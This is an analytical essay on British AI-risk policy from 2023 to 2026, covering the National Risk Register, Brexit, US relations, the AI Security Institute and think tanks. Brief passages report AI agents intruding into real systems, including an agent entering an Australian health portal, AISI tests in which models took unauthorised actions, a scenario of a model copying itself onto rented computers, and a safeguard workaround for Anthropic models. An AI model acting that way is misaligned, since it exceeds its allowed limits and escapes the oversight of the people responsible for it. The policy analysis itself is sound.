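The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) was the first edition to list AI as a risk in its own right. It came out in August 2023, two months after Sunak announced the summit. It classed AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance. Chronic risks build up over years and gradually weaken the economy, security or way of life. Acute risks are sudden events, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, that need an emergency response. Only acute risks receive scores for likelihood and impact.

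Some politicians thought this was too little. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, responded by asking Sunak to set up a sub-committee of the National Security Council on AI, according to Tech Monitor. In the same article Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser, praised the register's new openness. The following month Collins joined the advisory board of Hogarth's taskforce, so at least one senior official worked on both national risk and frontier AI.

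In July 2025 UK government officials moved the chronic risks into a separate publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, with its own method. It covers 26 risks, and officials gave none a probability because they judged that the usual assessments work less well for systemic, lasting problems. The section on AI deals mainly with frontier models, but the order of its concerns is closer to that of Brussels in 2023 than to that of Sunak's speech. It starts with biased outputs and unfair decisions, then covers tampering with training data, privacy, copyright, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. It says that frontier AI may be used to design bioweapons, but it does not mention loss of control.

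In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next national register would include loss of control. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the technology department's own AI risk register covered it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Civil servants were therefore taking the danger seriously, but they recorded it in a departmental document rather than in the national list that hospitals, councils and businesses use.

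The 2026 edition kept AI among the chronic risks. It added seven acute risks, including interference in democracy and cyberattacks (Defence Online, 2026), but none is an AI system acting on its own. The guide discusses AI mainly as something that makes cyberattacks faster, cheaper and easier for beginners. The departments responsible for each acute risk must now show how AI and other chronic risks could make it worse.

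Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the method itself keeps AI out. They write that the classified assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk less likely than once in 100,000 years. The two-year figure may be too short, since the official guide gives a five-year period for risks without malicious intent. Their broader objection still holds, because a planner who needs a likelihood before including a risk will struggle when experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

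It is therefore unlikely that the register led ministers to worry about superintelligence. In 2023 Downing Street seems to have influenced the register, rather than the reverse. The timing fits the pandemic better, but the pandemic began three years before the turn, so it cannot explain why the turn came when it did.

### Why Britain governs by risk

A broader version of the explanation concerns habits of government rather than one document. In *Risk and the limits of governance*, Rothstein, Borraz and Huber (2013) asked why "risk-based" government had spread so unevenly across Europe. They meant government that starts from the idea that the state cannot prevent every harm, and directs its effort according to how likely and how bad each one would be.

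In *Exploring national cultures of risk governance*, an article on the same research, Rothstein explains that management reforms and round-the-clock news put British officials under growing pressure to account for everything that went wrong. The language of risk gave them some protection from blame. If an agency has announced in advance that some floods are acceptable, the next flood is not necessarily a failure. Rothstein notes that the environment department had begun to speak of "making space for water" instead of flood defence. Probation officers whose clients committed violent crimes said that they had been managing risk, not guaranteeing public safety.

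Rothstein argues that this defence was harder to use on the continent. The French expect the state to provide security, and their constitution promises equality, which makes it awkward to protect some people and not others. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, vaccinating a third of the population would have stopped the spread, but the French health minister decided to vaccinate everyone because she had no legal grounds for choosing which third. In Germany the constitution obliges the state to protect people from dangers. The courts treat whether a danger exists as a yes-or-no question, so the state must act if there is one and may not interfere otherwise. They tolerate very small leftover risks but have no method for weighing larger ones against costs and benefits, and in the 1970s and 1980s they gave inconsistent rulings on how safe a nuclear reactor had to be. German flood policy aims to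 protect everyone, in villages and cities alike, from any flood likely to occur at least once a century.

This theory seems at first to predict the opposite of what happened in 2023. British governments had adopted risk-based methods largely to avoid overreacting. *From the 'Neurotic' to the 'Rationalising' State*, an earlier chapter on the same theme, quotes Tony Blair complaining in 2005 of pressure to eliminate risk "out of all proportion to the potential damage". A government with that outlook would be expected to dismiss a danger that many experts considered very unlikely.

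The theory better explains why Britain combined grave warnings with light remedies. A British prime minister can describe a danger as extreme but improbable, promise to study it, and decide that a law would be disproportionate for now, which is almost exactly what Sunak did in his October 2023 speech. A German chancellor who said the same might face an awkward question about the state's duty to protect its citizens. This comparison extends Rothstein's argument to a subject he did not discuss, and the record contains no evidence that any continental leader kept quiet about extinction for this reason. Von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, although she was already promoting a binding law.

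The AI Act is another problem for the theory, because the EU also calls it risk-based. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as Britain does. But EU legislators sorted uses of AI into legal categories with fixed duties, whereas British officials give a scenario a score and can change it in the next edition. By 2021 the EU had adopted the term "risk", but it had not accepted to the same extent that a risk could be left unregulated.

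### Planners in Germany and the Netherlands

The strongest argument against the idea that emergency planning set Britain apart is that other European countries did similar planning. EU law has required every member state to carry out a national risk assessment since 2013, and some had started earlier. The Dutch government has scored national disaster scenarios for likelihood and impact since 2008, the year of Britain's first risk register.

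German planners foresaw something like COVID-19 better than British ones did. In January 2013, Germany's federal civil protection office sent the Bundestag a report on a hypothetical pandemic, in which a new virus related to SARS spread from Asia and killed at least 7.5 million people in Germany in three waves over three years. The office analysed this scenario even though it expected such an event only once in 100 to 1,000 years. Between 2013 and 2018 it went on to study storms, a storm surge, a nuclear accident, a chemical leak and drought, but none of these studies was about AI.

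The Dutch have perhaps the longest experience of paying to prevent rare disasters. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people, the government decided that the dikes protecting the most populated part of the country should withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues cite Dutch flood policy as a model for planning when forecasts are unreliable. Yet Dutch politicians' main worry about algorithms was the benefits scandal.

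The Lords committee thought Britain could learn from the continent. It praised the German federal relief agency, whose roughly 80,000 members are almost all volunteers, and recommended that the government copy a Swedish brochure that tells households how to prepare for a crisis or war. Britain was not alone in routinely planning for rare disasters or in having a formal method of scoring them, so neither practice by itself can explain why only the British government organised a summit about catastrophic AI.

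The pandemic also struck continental Europe. According to the Lords report, Britain had the highest cumulative excess mortality in Europe after the first wave, which may have made its politicians more ashamed of their preparations. But COVID-19 overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy before it reached most of Britain, yet in November 2023 the Italian government joined France and Germany in resisting strict rules for foundation models.

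### Planning for AI incidents in 2026

British emergency planners began to treat loss of control over AI as a practical problem only in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health portal, and it took months for anyone to discover and disclose the intrusion.

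On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced a set of measures, which the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes. The firmest is an expansion of two pilot schemes in which officials used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems. The others are less settled:

- Ministers will "explore" changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a draft law to protect services such as hospitals and utilities, so that it covers AI systems that evade human oversight.
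- The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI are working out how the government should respond to a serious incident involving agents, which could spread faster and further than the emergencies it usually handles.
- Officials will look at how companies could identify and report near misses, meaning cases in which an AI system nearly caused serious harm.

*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) presents the changes to the bill as definite, but the government has committed only to considering them. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the effect of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined an incident. She added that reporting would achieve little unless companies monitored their agents, because companies had often reported breaches months late.

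These plans are closer than the register to what Mengesha and colleagues recommend. They suggest that a government imagine, for example, that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented computers, and then ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down. A government can find out this way that no one is responsible for such an event without knowing how likely it is. In a small trial, they assessed 13 of the 65 government capabilities they had listed. They judged that existing institutions could absorb part of the shock of an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological attack, but were much less ready for a loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. The ratings came from their own team, with at most two people scoring each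 capability, and they treat the figures as illustrative.

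## Was the British turn a product of Brexit?

Germany and the Netherlands planned for rare disasters much as Britain did, but they were in the EU and Britain had left. Britain voted to leave in June 2016, left on 31 January 2020, and followed most EU rules for another eleven months. People who trace the British turn to Brexit usually mean either that Brexit freed ministers to regulate AI in their own way or that it left them looking for something Britain could lead. These claims need different evidence, because a government can use new freedom to do less as well as more.

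### Freedom to do less

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) came out five months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. In it, ministers wrote that "having exited the EU, we have the opportunity" to take a pro-innovation approach, and they promised the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world.

The British government preferred to leave AI to existing regulators even before Britain left the EU. In 2018 it agreed with the House of Lords that a blanket law on AI would be inappropriate. The National AI Strategy later cited that position and defended it with practical arguments that an EU member state could also have made: it is hard to say where the AI in a product begins and ends, the harms differ from one use to another, and a regulator that already knows its industry can respond sooner than Parliament can. The strategy also acknowledged that regulators might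 contradict one another or leave gaps, and it postponed the decision to a white paper.

The white paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), appeared on 29 March 2023. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, wrote in the foreword that "having exited the European Union we are free" to choose an approach that would make Britain an AI superpower. That approach consisted of five principles:

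- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning a way to challenge a harmful decision

Existing regulators would apply the principles in their own fields. Ministers proposed no new law or AI regulator. They expected to later give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles, but said they would drop that plan if the voluntary version worked.

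British ministers illustrated the plan with an invented company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants. The EU's proposed AI Act set binding requirements for such a tool. The ministers would instead encourage the regulators for equality, data protection and employment agencies to write joint guidance on detecting bias and handling complaints. Applicants would still have some protection, because the company would have to obey existing equality and data protection law. British ministers and EU officials both worried about unfair shortlisting, but they disagreed about how much new law was needed to address it.

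The white paper contained very little about extreme risk. Its examples of harm were fake pornography, loan software that offers worse terms to some races, household devices that record conversations, a chatbot that recommends something dangerous, disinformation, and cyberattacks by people with few technical skills. Most of these resembled the harms that concerned the European Parliament. Only one sentence mentioned existential risk, as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a central team should monitor. In the next paragraph, ministers explained that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. They had gone further in 2021, when they wrote that they took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", a machine with abilities as broad as a person's whose goals conflict with human ones. They had asked the Office for AI, a small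 government unit, to coordinate work on assessing it.

Brexit's first effect on AI policy was therefore lighter regulation. Supporters saw the white paper that way too. In *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, Nuthi praised the absence of new legislation and predicted that Britain would have to use political capital to resist regulatory pressure from the EU. If ministers had only wanted to use their new freedom, they could have adopted this policy for growth without creating a safety institute.

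### A role for a country outside the bloc

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a visit to Washington, ten weeks after the government had declined to create an AI regulator for Britain. He also hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments share, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023). The summit's official purpose was to agree on ways to evaluate and monitor "the most significant risks from AI", according to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*.

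Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* (2023) noted that American and EU officials had met in Sweden in May to discuss rules for AI, but that Britain was not included. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* explains that Brexit had left Britain outside the Trade and Technology Council, where the United States and the EU discuss such matters. Critics told Sunak that Britain had lost influence by leaving a much larger bloc. He replied that no democracy except the United States could match Britain's AI companies, investment and research.

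Sunak (2023) went further five days later in *PM London Tech Week speech*, saying he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He compared the summit to COP, the annual United Nations conference on climate change. He boasted that investors put more money into technology in Britain than in France and Germany combined, but he did not mention Brexit or the EU.

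Sunak had campaigned to leave the EU. In November 2022, a month after he became prime minister, he told business leaders that regulatory freedom was "an important opportunity of Brexit", according to motoring.co.za's *PM Sunak says Britain will not pursue trade ties*, but he was talking about business in general. When ministers mentioned Brexit in their main documents on AI, they used it to explain why they would regulate lightly. In June Sunak justified the safety agenda by pointing to the warnings of AI's pioneers.

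The summit's venue and guest list suggest more strongly than the speeches do that Britain was looking for a role after Brexit. The first reports placed the summit in London, but the government moved it to Bletchley Park, where the mathematician Alan Turing had worked on German codes. In the 2021 strategy, ministers had named Turing as one of the pioneers who made Britain a world leader in AI. Hosting the Americans and the Chinese at Bletchley let Britain, a medium-sized country, present itself as one of the founders of the field.

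China's presence gave the summit a distinct purpose. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) recalls that when Sunak announced the event, some people complained that he was adding another process to a crowded field. The G7, a group of rich democracies that includes Britain but not China, had already begun its own talks on AI in Hiroshima. *3 reasons business should care about the UK AI Safety Summit*, a briefing by the consultancy Hanover, suggested that Sunak would have thought China's attendance vital to going further than those talks, even though some members of Parliament wanted to keep the discussion among allies.

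The EU and several of its members also attended, so the summit was hardly a snub to Brussels. A Downing Street insider told the New Statesman that "getting the US, EU and China in a room together" was incredible. The magazine observed that this made post-Brexit Britain sound like the next Geneva or Reykjavik, a place where bigger countries meet to settle things between themselves. Ciaran Martin was more generous in the Blavatnik School of Government article, calling the summit something of a coup that few people would have predicted at the height of the Brexit crisis.

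Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank that studies how Whitehall works, wrote *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (2023) a week before the event. He noted that Sunak might have less than a year left in office and might see AI as his best chance of a legacy. That could explain why Sunak called an international summit before Britain had settled its own rules. Gill also thought people should take Sunak at his word, since the summit was unlikely to win many votes.

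In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill credited Sunak with real if narrow results, including an agreement on testing models and an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. Gill wrote that a flexible alternative to a "rules-bound EU" was the kind of thing a post-Brexit Britain would want to show it could offer. But the alternative would carry less weight because Britain was now outside the larger trading bloc. Hardman likewise wrote in the *Spectator* article *What has Sunak's AI summit achieved?* that for Sunak the summit was partly about the country's "identity post-Brexit".

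Gill and Hardman know British politics well, but both were inferring a motive from the outside. Neither cites an official who remembers discussing the summit as an answer to Brexit. Gill also suggests that a prime minister nearing the end of a term may want a legacy, which could explain the summit without Brexit.

### Why a summit and an institute

The British government wanted to lead the world on AI without passing a law, which left it few options. A summit could produce an international agreement without requiring anyone to legislate, and a research institute gave ministers a respectable reason to wait. An institute that tested models also suited Sunak's view that understanding should come before regulation. He told journalists in October that Britain had "historically" been right to encourage innovation, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. Gill saw merit in the delay because it let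 the government adapt as the technology changed, but also wondered whether Britain was attempting too much too soon.

Some members of Parliament thought the delay would keep Britain from gaining the leadership it wanted. In August 2023 the House of Commons science committee warned that the EU and the United States were setting standards that would become the default unless Britain acted fast. The committee asked for a short, tightly focused AI bill, according to *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024), a briefing for a policy discussion in London. Five days after the summit, the government barely mentioned AI in the King's Speech, which announces its planned laws.

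Brexit may also have influenced Britain's choice to focus on frontier AI. Companies worldwide follow the EU's product rules to get access to its market, and Britain could not match that influence. Testing the most capable models depends less on the size of a country's market than on money, specialists and the cooperation of a handful of companies, one of which had its headquarters in London. A government looking for a distinctive role therefore had good reason to choose a subject in which the EU did not already lead.

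This is the best argument that Brexit influenced which risks Sunak talked about, as well as his diplomacy. It is still a guess, because no minister or official has said on record that they chose the subject for that reason. Many other subjects could also have given Britain the role it wanted. The climate conference it hosted in Glasgow in 2021, for example, gave it the prestige of a world summit without being about AI.

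### What Britain could not have done as a member

An EU member could have done nearly everything that made up the British turn. France held its own AI summit in Paris in February 2025, which a Chinese vice-premier attended, and had set up a national institute for AI evaluation and security a few days before. Spain created an agency to supervise AI in August 2023, while chairing the member states' negotiations on the AI Act. EU law also leaves national security to the member states, so a British institute inside the EU could have tested whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

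The white paper is a harder case. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state and overrides conflicting national laws. It bars member states from restricting AI in ways it does not authorise and makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models. A British government inside the EU could not leave hiring software to voluntary principles once the Act's high-risk rules applied, and Parliament could not write a separate law for frontier developers. *UK Versus EU* (Greene, 2024) counts the freedom Britain has outside the EU as an advantage, because a governing party in Britain can largely choose its own path. The Social Market Foundation, another London think tank, sees a potential "Brexit dividend" in being able to move faster than 27 countries that have to coordinate.

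In March 2023 the AI Act was still a draft, so Britain could have published the same five principles as an EU member, though EU law would soon have overtaken some of them. The only step that membership would clearly have ruled out later was a British law on frontier models, and Sunak chose not to pass one. Brexit kept Britain out of the AI Act, but his government could still have warned about extinction, held a summit and founded AISI as a member.

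Britain's freedom to set its own rules is also limited. A British company that sells hiring software in Germany has to meet EU requirements, and Britain no longer has a vote on them. The Institute for Government concluded in 2026 that Brexit had left Britain with no direct influence over EU regulation. It also cited research showing that British and EU rules now diverge mostly because the EU changes its rules and Britain does not keep up.

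Britain's lost EU vote might have mattered in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy resisted strict rules for foundation models. Member states decide such laws by a majority weighted by population, and it takes at least four of them to block one. A British government that still held the views in its March white paper would have been an obvious fourth. Brexit may therefore have made the EU's rules for powerful models stricter. But Sunak might have used EU membership to argue for tougher safety tests.

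Timing also counts against the Brexit explanation. Boris Johnson and Liz Truss governed outside the EU before Sunak did, and neither organised a summit about catastrophic risks from AI, though Johnson was very keen to show what an independent Britain could do. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, a 2023 journal article, records that governments after the referendum wanted growth from the technology. A wish to be important may explain why Sunak seized the chance in June 2023, but it arose from the alarm about AI that spring.

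Switzerland is a rough comparison because it never joined the EU and the AI Act does not bind its government. In February 2025 Swiss ministers decided to adapt existing laws sector by sector and to ratify an international convention on AI and human rights. They used their independence much as Britain had in its white paper, but did not go on to put extinction at the centre of their policy.

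## How much followed from Britain's ties with the United States?

British ministers may have framed AI risks differently from their continental counterparts because they talked about AI the way Americans did. Leaving the EU had made Britain's partnership with the United States more important, and nearly all the frontier developers were American. But Americans disagreed among themselves. The warnings about extinction came mostly from companies, scientists and non-profit organisations, many of them in California, while President Biden's government worried about a much wider range of harms. Donald Trump, who replaced Biden in January 2025, took a hard line against AI safety measures. If Britain had simply been following Washington, its framing should have changed as well.

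### How American ideas reached London

British officials could read the open letters, forum posts and company papers of 2023 on the day they appeared, and researchers moved between Oxford, Cambridge and the Californian laboratories without changing language or subject. American foundations had also funded some British research on extinction risk. These ties probably made the frontier-risk framing easier to adopt in London than in Paris. But they cannot have been enough, because Ireland shares the language and hosts the European headquarters of Google and Meta, but its ministers organised nothing like the Bletchley summit.

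The intelligence services are another possible channel. Britain and the United States have shared intercepted communications since the 1940s, in what became the Five Eyes group with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Digital Insider's *UK and US sign pact to develop AI safety tests* describes the two countries' 2024 partnership on AI as modelled on the cooperation between GCHQ and its American counterpart, the National Security Agency. But that comparison concerns how the partnership worked, not where the fear of AI came from. There is no public record of American agencies warning GCHQ about AI before Sunak announced his summit.

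The best-documented channel is the companies, since executives from OpenAI and Anthropic briefed both the White House and Downing Street. But the two governments reacted differently. Biden's October 2023 order on AI was much broader than Sunak's agenda. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, Biden's vice-president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech at the American embassy in London. She asked whether an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm does not also face an existential threat, a point Margrethe Vestager could have made in Brussels. The ideas behind the British turn were largely American, but the American government made them less central to its policy than Sunak made them to his.

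### The testing agreement of 2024

The Independent reported that companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed at Bletchley to a voluntary scheme in which government institutes would test new models before release. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the summit, but Sunak promised the British one a few days before the Americans announced theirs, so he was not copying them.

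On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan, the British science secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) gives its aim as the "safe, secure, and trustworthy development and use of advanced AI". According to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), Donelan told MPs that the institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluating models and an "interoperable" programme of work. Computer Weekly reported that the institutes also planned to exchange information and staff, and had committed to at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. By the end of the year they had jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

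Britain and the United States cooperated closely on how to measure risks, but each government could still decide which risks mattered most. Biden's officials could work on biased algorithms through other agencies while the American institute tested models with AISI.

### The Paris summit

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Three weeks later, on 10 and 11 February 2025, President Macron hosted an AI summit in Paris. In the final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), the signatories promised to advance the public interest and bridge digital divides. According to *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025), China was among the 58 countries that signed, along with the EU and the African Union. Britain and the United States did not sign.

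The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security. A Downing Street spokesman insisted, "This isn't about the US", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Many people doubted this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that it was hard to tell what in the declaration the government objected to. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open opportunities to work with American partners.

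The two governments gave nearly opposite reasons for not signing the summit statement. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that growth should come before safety. Britain complained that the statement did not take security seriously enough. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) cites reports that the Americans disliked the statement's wording, which reportedly included "sustainable and inclusive AI". Britain signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit, so it probably did not share that objection.

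Starmer's government may still have been glad to avoid standing with Macron against Trump in the new president's first month. A minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the official explanation almost word for word five months later, which shows only that the government had not changed its account. Whatever the motive, close ties with Washington did not oblige a country to refuse to sign. Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which belong to the Five Eyes alliance with Britain and the United States, all signed.

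### What AISI's new name changed

Three days after the summit, on 14 February, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle had mocked Sunak's inaction while in opposition. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, where Vance said the same day that free speech was in retreat in Britain and across Europe.

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Its remit at the founding had been broader, as a comparison of the two announcements shows:

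| Subject | Founding, 2023 | Renaming, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Included | Included, as the main focus |
| Bias | Included | Excluded |
| Speech | Misinformation included | Freedom of speech excluded; misinformation not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Included | Not mentioned |

The government also added a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory and a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

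Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Ten days later he told MPs that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focused on", and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere (Parallel Parliament, 2025). This is partly true, since Meyer (2025) describes the original institute as mainly concerned with weapons and loss of control, with only a partial focus on misinformation and bias. But Sunak had explicitly promised work on bias, and eWeek called the change a significant departure from the founding mandate. Some experts told The Independent that the change worried them (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

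The phrase about free speech is the strongest hint of American influence. A body that tests whether chatbots can help people make nerve gas has little reason to say it will leave free speech alone unless someone important suspects it of censorship. Vance had told the Paris summit that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". No published document shows that the Americans asked for the phrase, and British officials could have added it unprompted to please them.

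The AI Now Institute saw the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for military and security uses. The announcement gave the partnership a narrower purpose, to assess the risks of frontier AI.

The announcement dropped loss of control, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) kept studying it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) examined why models had taken unauthorised actions against outsiders during AISI's own tests. The researchers wanted to know whether AI systems reliably stay within the limits people set for them, which is the central technical question about loss of control. AISI also kept some of its work on society, including a large study of how chatbots persuade people. The main work it gave up was the study of bias, the part of its remit that a member of the European Parliament would have recognised most easily.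 The renaming therefore made British policy less like the continent's, even though ministers also stopped talking about extinction.

### The technology agreement of 2025

The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, four months after Britain renamed its own institute. On 18 September, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, nuclear power and quantum computing.

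The 2025 text, which the White House published as a *Memorandum of Understanding*, gives AISI and CAISI a shared mission "to promote secure AI innovation". They were to work on standards and measurement, study the abilities of the most advanced models and exchange staff, much as in the 2024 agreement. But the two governments also planned to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and to promote exports of their chips, data centres and models. AI safety was the subject of the 2024 memorandum and appeared in its title, but the 2025 text uses the word "safety" only in the part on nuclear energy.

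The agreement created no legal obligations and committed no money. It would take effect only alongside substantive progress on a wider trade deal. In December the United States suspended it. Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025) valued the agreement at $40 billion and linked the suspension to American concerns about British digital regulation and food standards. IT Pro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* names two British laws that the Americans disliked: a 2 per cent tax on large technology companies, which raises about £800 million a year, and the Online Safety Act, which requires companies to protect users from harmful content. Neither concerns frontier models, but a minister considering a law on OpenAI and Anthropic could see how Washington treated rules that cost American companies money.

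### Access to American models in 2026

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. It has no legal power to compel developers, and Parliament would have to pass a law to give it one (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Until 2026, AISI's access seemed to depend on how far the companies would cooperate, but then the American government began to decide who could use their models.

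Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, had alarmed officials in Washington that spring. In early May the administration announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had updated those with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. The White House had accepted the idea Sunak promoted in 2023, that a government should examine the most powerful models before release, but the alarm over Mythos explains this better than British persuasion does.

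On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way around their safeguards. The method was to ask a model to read a program's code and point out the flaws. Anthropic said that rival models could do the same and that security staff did it routinely. Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one, according to The Next Web. The administration later restored access.

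In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had not given AISI a new model to test before release. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra that same week, so the exclusion did not yet apply to every company.

The restriction soon became more general. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official gave the reason as "because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Henry de Zoete, who had arranged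 the companies' first briefings for Downing Street, was by then AISI's director and had to acknowledge that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

The administration withdrew the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. They conclude that AISI can no longer take early access for granted and should rely on it less. They would like it to support British testing companies and act as an "honest broker" between countries, since it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers. Acting as a broker would be difficult while AISI needs US permission to see the best models.

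By the autumn of 2026 the British and American governments described the problem in similar terms. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, who called frontier AI a question of national security and also of "democratic power". The US government had gone further on remedies. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, while British ministers were still considering how companies might report near misses. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a British government that could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover.

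### Did Britain follow Washington?

The timing makes it unlikely that the American government caused the British turn. In 2023 it framed AI's risks more broadly than Sunak did, and when its policy changed in 2025, Britain's changed only in part. British ministers dropped "safety" from AISI's name, stopped its work on bias and signed an agreement about innovation. But the institute kept testing frontier models for the dangers Sunak had listed, and in July 2025 Twycross wrote that the government still intended to legislate on AI. Some of the new emphasis on growth was Labour's own. Starmer published his plan for using AI to expand the economy on 13 January 2025, two months after Trump's election but a week before his inauguration.

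Canada and Australia share Britain's language and its intelligence ties with the United States, but neither government put extinction at the centre of its AI policy in 2023. This suggests that those ties alone don't explain Britain's position. American companies and non-profit organisations influenced British ideas more than the American government did, but they had access to other governments too.

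The case for American influence is stronger on remedies. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed a promised AI bill as they sought to align with the Trump administration. Twycross's letter also made any law conditional on its fitting "a broader global approach to AI security", a condition that is hard to meet while the United States, home to most of the developers, objects. The suspended technology deal gave ministers another reason for caution. None of this explains Sunak's original decision not to legislate. In October 2023 Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, while Sunak asked only for voluntary access. Washington had not forced Britain to adopt a lighter policy than its own.

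The EU also depends on American models and faced pressure from Trump, yet the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. A similar British law would have helped the AI Security Institute (AISI) if a company had simply been unwilling to give it access. It would have helped less in June 2026, because Parliament cannot order an American company to break an American export order. AISI needs no permission to test models that anyone can download, but those are not the most capable. It found that the hacking skills of two leading Chinese downloadable models matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

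## Did British think tanks and campaigners agree with the government?

Most disagreed with the government, but for opposite reasons. Unions and rights groups thought Sunak had focused on the wrong dangers. ControlAI, which campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence, agreed with him about the danger but thought he had done far too little about it. Of the better-known organisations, the Tony Blair Institute took the position closest to the policy he adopted.

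### What five organisations wanted

The Ada Lovelace Institute was mainly concerned with decisions that algorithms make about ordinary people. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set it up in 2018 and remains its main funder. *Regulating AI in the UK* (July 2023) examined the government's white paper and found that people had little protection in areas that no regulator fully covered, such as recruitment. It called for Parliament to place a legal duty on regulators to apply the white paper's principles, and suggested an ombudsman for complaints about AI. It also called for oversight of the most powerful models, with developers of foundation models reporting to the government on their work.

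The Tony Blair Institute worried most that Britain would fall behind. Its largest donor is Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle, which sells computing power to AI developers. *A New National Purpose* (June 2023), which Blair launched with the former Conservative leader William Hague, proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel to research and test advanced AI, and recommended that Britain diverge from EU rules. Sunak announced AISI, which had a similar role, four months later. But he may not have taken the idea from Blair, because he had talked about a research centre modelled on CERN the week before the report came out.

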